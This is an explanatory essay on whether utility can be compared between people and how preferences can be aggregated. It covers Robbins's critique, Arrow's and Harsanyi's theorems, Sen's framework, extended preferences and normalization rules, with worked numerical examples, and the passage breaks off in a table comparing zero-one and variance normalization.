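# Comparing utility between people and aggregating their preferences

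## What does it mean to compare utility between people, and why did Robbins say science cannot?

To compare utility between people is to judge that one person is better off than another, or that one person would gain more from something than another would lose. Economists and philosophers have argued about such judgements since the nineteenth century, because any rule that adds up benefits across a population depends on them. Most people make these judgements in small matters without noticing. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) starts with the example of someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to a friend. One obvious consideration is which friend would enjoy the concert most. Officials face the same question, with more at stake, when they decide who should receive public help.

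### What the numbers mean for one person

Most economists now use "utility" to mean a number that represents how much a person prefers an option. Some authors use it to mean felt satisfaction or welfare instead.

Suppose one of the friends, Anna, would rather hear the concert than see a film, and rather see a film than stay at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. This is ordinal utility, in which only the order of the numbers has meaning. It is enough for most branches of economic theory, but it can't show whether Anna thinks the concert would be much better than the film or only slightly better. We need cardinal utility for that, because it also gives meaning to the relative size of the differences between one person's numbers.

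John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get cardinal utility out of choices. Offer Anna the film for certain, or a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. When *p* is low she takes the film, when it is high she takes the lottery, and somewhere in between she does not mind which. Say that point is *p* = 0.8. Now set staying at home at 0 and the concert at 1. The lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and since Anna is indifferent, the film must be worth 0.8 as well. So for her the step from home to film is four times the step from film to concert. (The method requires some consistency. Her preferences must form a complete ranking, for instance, and mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a choice must not reverse it.)

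But the 0 and the 1 that set the zero and unit of Anna's scale were arbitrary. If we multiply all her numbers by 50 and add 100, home becomes 100, the film 140 and the concert 150. The lottery now comes to 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140, still equal to the film. Any positive multiple of her numbers, plus any constant, describes her preferences equally well.

The choice of scale starts to matter when we compare two people. Ben has the same order of preferences but is indifferent at *p* = 0.5, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the film is worth 0.5 to him. If both friends would otherwise see the film, the ticket seems to add 0.2 to Anna's utility and 0.5 to Ben's, so Ben should have it. But if we multiply Anna's numbers by ten, which changes nothing about her, the ticket adds 2 to her utility and she should have it instead. No choice either friend makes, among certain outcomes or lotteries, is evidence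 for one pair of scales over the other.

The Pareto principle avoids the difficulty by never weighing one person against another. It holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. The principle is hard to object to, but it doesn't help here because Anna and Ben each want the ticket for themselves.

### Levels and differences

Deciding who should get the ticket requires a difference comparison, which is a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another gains or loses. A level comparison is a judgement that one person is better off than another. The person who is worse off may also gain less from a change. Ben might be ill and lonely, far worse off than Anna, and still get less out of Mozart than she does.

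Moral theories differ in which kind of comparison they need. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility, needs only comparisons of differences, because adding a constant to all of Ben's numbers raises every total by the same amount without changing the ranking. John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members, if stated in terms of utility, needs comparisons of levels but not of differences.

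Harsanyi adds that these positions cannot be combined freely. Someone who accepts cardinal utility and level comparisons must also accept difference comparisons. Suppose Anna at home is exactly as well off as Ben at home, and Anna at the film is exactly as well off as Ben at the concert. Then Anna gains as much by going from home to the film as Ben gains by going from home to the concert, which fixes the exchange rate between their units of utility. Someone who accepts only ordinal utility can accept level comparisons but not difference comparisons, because if Anna's gains could be compared with Ben's, they could be compared with each other through his, and her utility would be cardinal.

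### The argument for redistribution, and where it breaks

In the early 1930s many English economists thought their science had already settled one large difference comparison, the one between rich and poor. Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, set out their reasoning in order to show where it fails. (The wording below is that of the second edition, of 1935, in which Robbins left this part unaltered apart from a few supplementary remarks.) It goes like this:

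1. The more a person has of anything, the less that person values an additional unit of it.
2. So the more real income a person has, the less that person values additional income.
3. So an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.
4. So a transfer from rich to poor raises total utility, provided it does not appreciably reduce production.
5. So such transfers are "economically justified".

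The third step does not follow from the first two, because it concerns two different people, while the second step concerns only one person at two different incomes.

Suppose, for example, that each person's utility from an income *y* is *k* log *y*, where *k* is that person's sensitivity to income. One more pound then adds roughly *k*/*y*, which shrinks as income grows for any *k*. If a rich person with £100,000 and a poor person with £10,000 have the same *k*, a pound is worth ten times as much to the poor person. If the rich person's *k* is ten times larger, a pound is worth the same to both, and no transfer between them raises the total. The law of diminishing marginal utility holds in both cases. We cannot learn *k* from either person's choices, for the same reason that we could not learn Anna's unit from hers.

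Robbins, who was talking about felt satisfaction, contrasted two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether A, at certain prices, prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or put A in the situation and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction at the margin. A blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and introspection gives neither person access to the other's mind. Robbins added that economics can explain trade without such comparisons. To explain why someone buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist needs the buyer's ranking of bread against other uses of sixpence, and the baker's ranking too, but doesn't need to compare their satisfaction.

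Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins wrote that we might "poke fun at him", or call the valuation hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but "we could not show that he was wrong in any objective sense". We would have no proof of our own view either.

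Robbins objected to presenting people's equal capacity for satisfaction as a scientific finding. He was not forbidding comparisons between people or defending the rich. He accepted that Western democracies assume equal capacity for purposes of public finance, and that they may justify the assumption by general convenience or by "ultimate standards of obligation". He also objected to the fifth step, because even if science could show that a policy raised total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry out the policy.

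Robbins was plainer in 1938, in a short reply to the economist Roy Harrod, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), which opens by suggesting that their disagreement had few practical implications. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* reproduces the key passages. Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and thought that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are mostly "morally revolting". He wanted economists to state their premise. If they assume that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, they may say that a transfer raises social welfare, but the justification for that assumption is "more ethical than scientific".

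The argument ran on for years despite Robbins's concession. According to Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, critics such as Harrod wanted their policy advice to carry the authority of science, the one thing Robbins would not grant. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two younger economists from his circle, tried to recover that authority in 1939 without comparing utility between people. On their test, a policy is advisable if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. But Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can approve a change and then approve reversing it, and Ian Little objected in 1950 that recommending a policy because compensation would be possible is already a value judgement.

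### Fallible, or without any answer?

Harsanyi thought the difficulty was exaggerated. He argued that common psychological laws connect people's circumstances, upbringing and temperament to the utility they get. We know these laws poorly, so we make mistakes, especially about people whose culture is very different from ours, but being prone to error doesn't make a judgement meaningless. He admitted that some comparisons may be impossible. If a group of people say they deeply enjoy some very esoteric abstract art that leaves an observer cold, the observer may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

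This answers anyone who calls comparisons nonsense, but it may not answer Robbins. With most estimates of hidden quantities, a better measurement can later show how far off the estimate was. The visitor's claim about his caste is troubling because it is hard to think of any measurement that could test it this way.

Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people show the same preferences and the same expressive reactions, it is unscientific to assume, without evidence, a hidden difference in how much they feel. A sceptic can reply that scientific method gives us no reason to assume they feel the same amount either.

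Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes underdetermined claims from indeterminate ones. A claim is underdetermined when the evidence is consistent with both it and a rival that contradicts it. It is indeterminate when, in addition, there is no fact about which of them is true. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that physical theories are underdetermined even by all possible observations, but he did not conclude that physics has no subject matter. He thought translation was indeterminate as well. A speaker who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with enough adjustments elsewhere in the translation, both readings fit everything the speaker does. People still translate, and they choose the simpler scheme.

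List argues that comparisons of utility are in much the same position. Even if we knew everyone's choices among lotteries and had readings of their faces, heartbeats and neural activity, one could still maintain that one person feels everything a thousand times more strongly than others and shows it a thousand times less. To exclude this, we must assume that the same reading goes with the same utility in everybody. Harsanyi's principle supports that assumption as good method, though no observation requires it. List also describes a second solution, which needs only data on choices. One can stipulate, on moral grounds, that certain conditions count equally for all, for instance that moving from deprivation to having all one needs is the same gain for everyone. Combined with preferences over lotteries, this stipulation fixes a common unit of utility.

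List accepts Robbins's main point, that observation alone does not settle comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible or arbitrary. The remaining dispute is whether a preference for the simpler hypothesis belongs to science. If it does, we may reject the visitor's claim wherever the two castes choose and react alike, for the same reason we reject other undetectable differences. Robbins would still be right that nobody had refuted the claim.

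### What survey ratings can add

Researchers routinely average survey answers in which people rate their lives out of ten, but these ratings may not be comparable either, because one person's 7 may be another person's 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to measure and remove this discrepancy in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate aspects of their lives on sliders from 0 to 100. The same people answered 18 calibration questions designed to have the same true answer for everybody. Some described an imaginary person's life, and others were purely visual, such as how dark a circle is.

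If two people rate the same circle differently, they are presumably using the slider differently. The researchers found that, apart from errors, each respondent's calibration answers were close to a linear transformation of anyone else's. Two numbers per person are therefore enough to describe the differences. A "shifter" moves all the answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or bunches them together. Suppose the average respondent rates three items 30, 50 and 70, and Carla rates them 40, 55 and 70. Her ratings are three quarters of the average respondent's plus 17.5, so if she rates her life at 85, the corrected rating is (85 − 17.5) / 0.75 = 90. A handful of calibration questions gives too noisy a result for one individual, so the researchers instead correct averages, variances and correlations across the sample.

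When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for scale use and random response error, the variance in well-being across people fell by more than half, which means that much of the apparent inequality came from how people answer. The corrections barely changed the relation between life satisfaction and demographic traits, but they changed several of the corresponding results for anxiety. About three fifths of the variation in scale use appeared across all kinds of question, so a general correction misses the rest. As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their own height and weight on the slider, and the corrected ratings tracked the real figures more closely.

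A shifter and a stretcher correspond to a zero and a unit, which Anna's and Ben's choices left open. But they belong to the reporting scale, and getting from there to utility takes further assumptions. Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on*, lists four that the correction itself requires. One person's scale use must be a linear transformation of another's, everyone must perceive the calibration items alike, people must use the slider the same way for circles as for their own lives, and errors must be independent. Robbins would have objected to the third, because how someone rates circles bears on their satisfaction only if the same habits carry over. Even if they do, the method corrects only how people report a feeling and cannot detect whether two people with identical corrected reports feel it equally strongly.

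Kaiser also notes that equal steps on the corrected scale need not be equal steps in the underlying state, and that the reported quantity may not be utility at all. Some evidence suggests that the steps differ in value. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, had 300 people in the UK rate five imaginary lives for satisfaction and choose between certain outcomes and gambles over such lives. Most respondents' choices implied that a step up the scale is worth more near the bottom than near the top. Like the example of Anna, the film and the concert, this finding describes the shape of a person's utility. Choices among gambles do not fix each respondent's unit of utility, which still has to be set by some other means.

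## What can be concluded about society with and without such comparisons?

If nobody can compare one person's unit of utility with another's, a society could still try to make decisions from people's rankings alone, as it does in elections. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how well this could work. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he adopted the view that had spread among economists since Robbins's critique and stated it more bluntly. Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), quotes Arrow's statement that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

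### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is the obvious way to combine rankings, but it can go round in circles. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, an article that preceded the book, imagined three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. Suppose they rank the options like this, best first:

- Voter 1: disarmament, cold war, hot war
- Voter 2: cold war, hot war, disarmament
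- Voter 3: hot war, disarmament, cold war

In a community of three voters, voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war, and voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament. Whatever the community picks, a majority would rather have something else. Arrow thought the US Congress had recently shown this pattern over federal aid to schools.

Other voting methods avoid this particular cycle. Arrow proved that they all run into some trouble of their own. In the later version of his theorem, he looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into a social ranking and meets four conditions:

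1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete social ranking without cycles.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too (the Pareto principle).
3. The social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

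If there are at least three options and at least two people (but not infinitely many), no rule meets all four.

The reasoning is short for two people, Ann and Bob, whose own rankings have no ties. Suppose Ann prefers *x* to *y*, Bob prefers *y* to *x*, and society sides with Ann. By independence, it must side with her whenever they disagree about this pair in this way. Now let Ann rank the options *x*, *y*, *z* and Bob *y*, *z*, *x*. Society puts *x* above *y* because it sides with Ann, and *y* above *z* because both prefer *y* to *z*. It must therefore put *x* above *z*, siding with Ann on another pair. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that she is a dictator.

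The same would happen if society ever sided with Bob, so society must rank two options as tied whenever Ann and Bob disagree about them. Suppose Ann ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, from best to worst, and Bob ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, so society ranks *x* above *y*. They disagree about *y* and *z*, so society ranks those two as tied, and *x* must therefore rank above *z*. But Ann and Bob also disagree about *x* and *z*, so those two must be tied, which is a contradiction.

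### Why strength of preference drops out

Arrow defended independence with the example of a voting method that clubs often use. Each voter gives four points to a first choice, three to a second, and so on. Suppose two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Then *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out and the voters give three, two and one points, *x* and *z* tie on 7, although every voter had ranked *y* below *x*.

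The points method reacts to *y* because it treats distance in the ranking as a sign of how strong a preference is. With *y* between *x* and *z*, the first two voters seem to prefer *x* more strongly. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, repeats an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that shows why one might distrust such signs. Two voters disagree about two candidates and also rank 98 people who aren't available. One voter is very discerning and places all 98 at separate steps between the two candidates. The other cares about a single issue and sorts everybody into two camps. If we count steps, the first voter's preference is 99 times as strong, but the single-issue voter may well care more.

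Independence also prevents the rule from using better evidence. To find that Anna's step from home to film was four times her step from film to concert, we needed her choices among lotteries over all three. If we look only at the film and the concert, we can set the film at 0 and the concert at 1 however much she prefers the concert. Roberts (2006) makes the general point in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that comparing one person's utility differences takes at least three options, and under independence the rule can't use the third when ranking the other two.

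Arrow knew that his conditions excluded comparisons between people, and even restated his theorem as a result about what follows from excluding them. He kept the exclusion and proposed relaxing the first condition instead, by supposing that members of a society share enough of their values to rule out the troublesome combinations of rankings. Sen thought this a poor remedy for questions about distribution, because majority voting tends to cycle when people are dividing a cake and each wants the largest possible share.

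### What different comparisons allow

In 1970 Sen proposed a more general framework, in which the rule receives each person's utility numbers instead of their rankings. We have to specify which changes to those numbers are only changes of scale, and the social ranking must stay the same under all of them. The more changes we include, the less information the rule can use.

Take two options with these utilities:

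| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Worst-off person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *x* | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| *y* | 7 | 6 | 13 | 6 |

The sum is higher for *x* than for *y*, 14 to 13. But if we double Bob's numbers, it is higher for *y*, 19 to 18, so anyone who thinks Bob's unit is arbitrary can't use the sum. Adding a constant to his numbers wouldn't change which option has the higher sum.

Maximin, Rawls's rule of judging by the worst-off person, favours *y*. If we subtract 8 from Ann's numbers, she has 2 under *x* and −1 under *y*, so she is the worst-off person in both cases and maximin favours *x*. Maximin therefore requires comparable levels, but its answer stays the same if we apply the same order-preserving formula to everybody's numbers. For example, if we replace every number in the original table with its logarithm, maximin still favours *y*, but the sum switches from *x* to *y*, because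 7 × 6 is more than 10 × 4.

The main results fit in a table, although the last column also depends on some further conditions.

| What we can compare between people | Harmless changes of scale | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinal utility) | A separate order-preserving change for each person | Dictatorship |
| Nothing (cardinal utility) | A separate positive multiple and constant for each person | Dictatorship |
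| Differences only | The same positive multiple for all, separate constants | The sum |
| Levels only | The same order-preserving change for all | Rules favouring the worst off |
| Levels and differences | The same positive multiple and constant for all | The sum, or a rule favouring the worst off |

The second row is Sen's own result. It may be surprising, because cardinal utility contains much more information than a ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Independence means that when the rule compares two options, it can use only two numbers for each person. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, Ann's 10 and 7 become 100 and 1 if we multiply by 33 and subtract 230. The rule can therefore use only the order of each person's two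 numbers, so Arrow's theorem applies as before.

The third row goes back to a theorem that d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published in 1977. As Roberts explains, if we can compare differences and nothing else, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are weighted sums. To make the weights equal we need anonymity, the condition that it must not matter who has which utility. (When two sums are equal, the rule may still use other information to choose between the options.)

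Roberts showed that if only utility levels can be compared between people, the rule must judge each option by the utility of a single person in it. With anonymity, this person is whoever occupies a certain position in the utility ranking, which could be the bottom, the middle or the top. A further condition, minimal equity, is needed to select the bottom. Roughly, it requires a rule to give people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility. So comparing levels doesn't commit anyone to caring most about the worst off unless they also assume some concern for equality.

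People who use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can't stay in the fourth row because, as Harsanyi argued, if cardinal utility levels can be compared between people, so can differences. In Sen's terms, comparable levels require the same rescaling formula for everyone, and cardinal utility requires that formula to multiply by a positive number and add a constant, which together give the last row.

There the theorems no longer settle which rule to use. Blackorby and Bossert describe a result for three or more people that requires anonymity, minimal equity, a stronger Pareto principle, and that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Only two kinds of rule satisfy these conditions, the sum and leximin, which works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. If we replace minimal equity with continuity, which prevents tiny changes in utility from causing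 abrupt reversals, only the sum remains.

Leximin ranks utilities of 5 and 6 above utilities of 4.999 and 1,000, and still does if the 4.999 rises to 4.999999. At exactly 5, the ranking abruptly reverses. A utilitarian will see this as a defect, while someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off may accept it.

Even the last row leaves out things that many people care about. In an example from Roberts, a society considers utilities of 10 and 10 exactly as good as 8 and 14. Doubling every number and subtracting 10 only changes the scale, so the society must also consider 10 and 10 exactly as good as 6 and 18. It therefore can't require proportionally larger gains for one person as the other falls further behind. It also can't take account of whether everyone is desperately poor or immensely rich, because adding the same constant to everybody's utility doesn't change how it ranks outcomes.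 Allowing for these concerns requires more than comparable levels and differences. If the scale also had a meaningful zero, for instance, a society could add up the square roots of people's (positive) utilities.

### Nero and the other Romans

Sen proposed a middle position between exact comparisons of utility and none, which he called partial comparability. For example, he thought we could say with little difficulty that Nero did not gain more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without being able to match everyone's utilities one to one.

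*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010) describes Sen's model of such comparisons, in which each person's utility gets a weight but we know only the range of acceptable weights. One option is better than another if its weighted sum is larger throughout that range. For example, if Ann gains 3 units and Bob loses 2 in going from *y* to *x*, and one of Bob's units is worth *k* of Ann's, then *x* is better whenever 3 is more than 2*k*, or *k* is below 1.5. We can therefore rank *x* above *y* if we know that *k* lies between 0.5 and 1.4, but we can't rank them if we know only that it lies between 0.5 and 3. The Pareto principle corresponds to allowing every positive *k*, so it can't rank them either.

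Pivato argues that such rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to fund disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. That seems right when the gains and losses are very unequal. But somebody still has to choose the range. Robbins's visitor would insist on one that includes ten to one in his caste's favour, and the model does not exclude such a range.

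Sen also questioned whether we should compare satisfaction at all. People who live in lasting poverty or under oppression may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, but they are still deprived. His framework works equally well with incomes, or with what people are able to do and be. Robbins's objection was about access to other people's minds, so it has less force against these comparisons, though we then have to decide how much each part of a good life counts.

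### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi had already reached a weighted sum by another route, and his premises did not include any comparison between people. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a modern version. It assumes that:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which gives the *n* people utilities *U*₁, *U*₂, ..., *U*ₙ.
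2. Society's preferences among lotteries satisfy the same conditions, which gives society a utility *W*.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

It follows that

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ,

apart from a constant that has no effect on the ranking. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody prefers the reverse, we can choose weights that are all positive.

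By the third assumption, two lotteries that give everyone the same utilities must have the same *W*, so *W* depends only on individual utilities. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. A fair coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of ½. Because society also evaluates lotteries by expected utility, *W* for the coin toss must be halfway between its values for the two options. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any probabilities, so *W* has no curvature and must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. Maximin violates this condition because it scores each option at 0 but the coin toss at ½.

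Arrow's theorem does not rule out Harsanyi's result, because Harsanyi takes one set of individual preferences as given. He doesn't require society to rank two options the same way if people's preferences about other options change.

Peter Diamond and Sen were early critics of the second assumption. Suppose society thinks it equally good for Anna or Ben to have the concert ticket. The assumption implies that tossing a coin can be no better than handing the ticket to Anna, though many people would find the coin fairer. Hosoya quotes Harsanyi's 1975 answer that people who act for others should, if anything, follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen replied that he did not believe higher standards meant accepting this assumption.

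The theorem gives the form of the rule but does not determine the weights. Suppose both weights are 1 in the example of Ann and Bob, so that *W* is 14 for *x* and 13 for *y*. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten does not change her preferences, and if her weight is divided by ten, *W* is still 0.1 × 100 + 4 = 14 for *x* and 0.1 × 70 + 6 = 13 for *y*. The same rule therefore weights Ann and Bob equally in the original units but gives Bob ten times Ann's weight in the new ones. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units, either by comparing utility between people or by adopting a convention in place of such comparisons.

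The result still holds approximately if a planner violates unanimous preferences slightly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) considers a planner who may rank *y* above *x* even though everyone likes *x* at least as much, but only by a margin of at most ε in the planner's utility. Nascimento proves that this utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. For example, if the planner's utility runs from 0 to 1 and violations are at most 0.04, it is within 0.02 of such a sum. The planner must still evaluate lotteries by expected utility, and the weights are no more determined than before, since a change in a person's scale can be offset by a change in that person's weight.

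### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi regarded his theorem as support for utilitarianism. Sen objected that the utilities in the sum come from choices among lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are the square roots of their welfare. Option *x* still gives them utilities of 10 and 4, and a third option, *z*, gives them 8 and 7. Harsanyi's sum favours *z*, by 15 to 14. But their welfare is 100 and 16 under *x*, and 64 and 49 under *z*, so total welfare is higher under *x*, by 116 to 113. Harsanyi's theorem remains true, but the rule adds up square roots of welfare, so a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare would reject the rule.

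Harsanyi rejected the complaint, which Arrow and John Rawls had also made, that such utilities merely express attitudes to gambling. He pointed out that differences between them correspond directly to behaviour. Saying that Anna gains more from swapping home for the film than from swapping the film for the concert means that she would rather have the film for certain than an even chance of the concert or an evening at home. On this view, her choices under risk show how much the outcomes matter to her. But she would choose the same way if she valued the two steps equally and disliked taking chances, and we can't tell from her choices among lotteries which is true.

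A separate theorem by Charles Harvey yields a weighted sum of utilities that do measure the strength of each improvement. Hosoya proves that each person's two utilities must agree, up to a choice of zero and unit, if the assumptions of both Harsanyi's and Harvey's theorems hold and people's situations can vary independently enough of one another. Hosoya traces this result to Harsanyi's third assumption, which makes society exactly as willing as Ann to take a risk when a lottery affects only her. Hosoya thinks that someone acting for society should often be more careful. Anyone who wants to keep welfare separate from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can reject the assumption on these grounds, but then society will sometimes overrule Ann about a risk that affects only her.

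## Can comparisons be derived from people's preferences?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so he still needed a way to compare one person's utility with another's. He thought preferences could provide it if we asked people about lives other than their own. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation, where being someone includes having their tastes. Someone might prefer being Ben at the Mozart concert, with Ben's love of music, to being Anna at the same concert, with her milder interest. Arrow and others call imagining oneself as another person in this way "extended sympathy".

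### The impartial observer

In the 1950s Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of being anyone in them. The observer would take on that person's tastes and temperament as well as their circumstances. Let *V*(*A*, *R*) be the observer's utility from being in position *A* with psychological traits *R*. With *n* people, the observer's expected utility is

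[*V*(*A*₁, *R*₁) + *V*(*A*₂, *R*₂) + ... + *V*(*A*ₙ, *R*ₙ)] / *n*,

so the observer ranks societies by average utility. The numbers can be added because they all come from one person's utility function.

Suppose an observer values being Anna at 0.4 at home, 0.8 at the film and 0.9 at the concert, and being Ben at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. These numbers fit both friends' own choices among lotteries. If whoever doesn't get the concert ticket sees the film, the average is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 when Anna gets the ticket and (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 when Ben does, so Ben should have it. But a second observer might value being Anna at 0, 0.8 and 1, and being Ben at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. These numbers fit the friends' choices equally well, but now Anna should have the ticket, because the average is 0.75 when she gets it and 0.7 when Ben does.

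### Would all observers agree?

Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would all have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016) reconstruct his argument in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure than a quiet life and a taste for quiet, and another person would rather have the reverse. Something must have caused this difference, such as their genes or upbringing. Harsanyi proposed including these causes in the description of the two lives. He thought the disagreement would then disappear, because the same psychological laws apply to everybody.

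Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what produces a preference with what the preference is about. He imagines someone whose preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on age *t*:

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

The formula for *U* only ranks mixes of comfort and excitement within each age, so we can't use it to tell how the person feels about ageing. With 1,000 units of comfort, 10 units of excitement and logarithms to base 10, *U* rises from 1.5 at age 25 to 2 at age 50, as if the person liked getting older. Dividing the formula by *t*/100 doesn't change how it ranks the mixes at any given age, but the result now falls from 6 to 4 between the same two ages.

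The same goes for Harsanyi's psychological laws. They might give one formula for how upbringing shapes extended preferences, but it would produce a different ranking for each upbringing. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that he would care less about knowledge if he were a financial adviser, but he makes the comparison with the values he has now.

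Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If I took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so how good that life would be for me is how good it is for Ben. The same is true for anyone who imagines being Ben. If people prefer whichever life would be better for them, they should therefore all rank these lives alike. Broome accepts everything except the last step. My preferring Ben's life to Anna's can hardly make Ben better off than Anna. And if a life's goodness doesn't depend on my preference, two reasonable people can weigh knowledge and wealth differently without either being mistaken.

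### A trilemma for extended preferences

A more basic worry is that Anna cannot be Ben, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to prefer being him. Greaves and Lederman think this worry can be answered. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper knows that somebody is spilling sugar in a supermarket and only later realises "I am making a mess". We already need to explain beliefs like this about who one is, and whatever explains them should also explain preferences about who one is. People can also prefer things they know they cannot have, as when someone who is ill would rather be well.

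Their main objection concerns the theory that extended preferences were meant to rescue, on which people's lives go better the more their own preferences are satisfied. Suppose Olga wants to be an academic and Neil wants to be a banker. Each of them ranks four lives, best first:

- Olga: Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic, Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker
- Neil: Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker, Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic

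Neil and Olga both rank Neil's academic life above Olga's, and Olga's banking life above Neil's. Suppose we respect these shared rankings and also let each person decide which job is better for them. The resulting ranking is circular, because Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, who is better off than Olga as a banker, who is better off than Neil as a banker, who is better off than Neil as an academic.

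Harsanyi would have avoided this by requiring all observers to accept Olga's preferences about her own life and Neil's about his. But Olga may think so little of banking that she would rather have Neil's tastes frustrated than satisfied if she had to have them. She could prefer this while being well informed and rational in the ordinary sense. If observers are allowed to think this way, extended preferences can conflict with the theory they were supposed to support.

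We could instead say that rational, informed people know which lives are better and never prefer a worse one. Observers would then have to defer to Neil about his own life. But one life could then be better than another only if no rational, informed person preferred the other, and in any sizeable country someone almost always will. A single person who regarded education as a curse could prevent us from saying that an educated person is better off than an otherwise similar person without schooling.

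The remaining possibility is to require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. All rational people then agree, so at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational. The explanation also becomes circular, because the facts about welfare are supposed to come from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about mathematics.

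The legal scholar Matthew Adler tried to derive comparisons without assuming that people's extended preferences agree. His rule is that one life is at least as good as another if and only if everyone's rational extended preferences rank it at least as high. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman object that this again leaves most lives incomparable, because people's values differ so much. Other ways of combining extended preferences are subject to a version of Arrow's theorem, and they think the most promising response is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adler also treats a ranking of two different people's lives as a judgement about who is better off, which may be a sensible way to make comparisons but no longer derives them from preferences.

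### Putting everyone on the same scale

Normalization rules fix each person's utility scale so that the numbers can be added, using only people's preferences about their own lives. The zero-one rule sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, so a move from worst to best counts equally for everyone. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average.

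The two rules can disagree. Here Ann's and Bob's utilities are already on the zero-one scale:

| Option | Ann | Bob | Zero-one sum | Equal-variance sum | Equal-variance sum without D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

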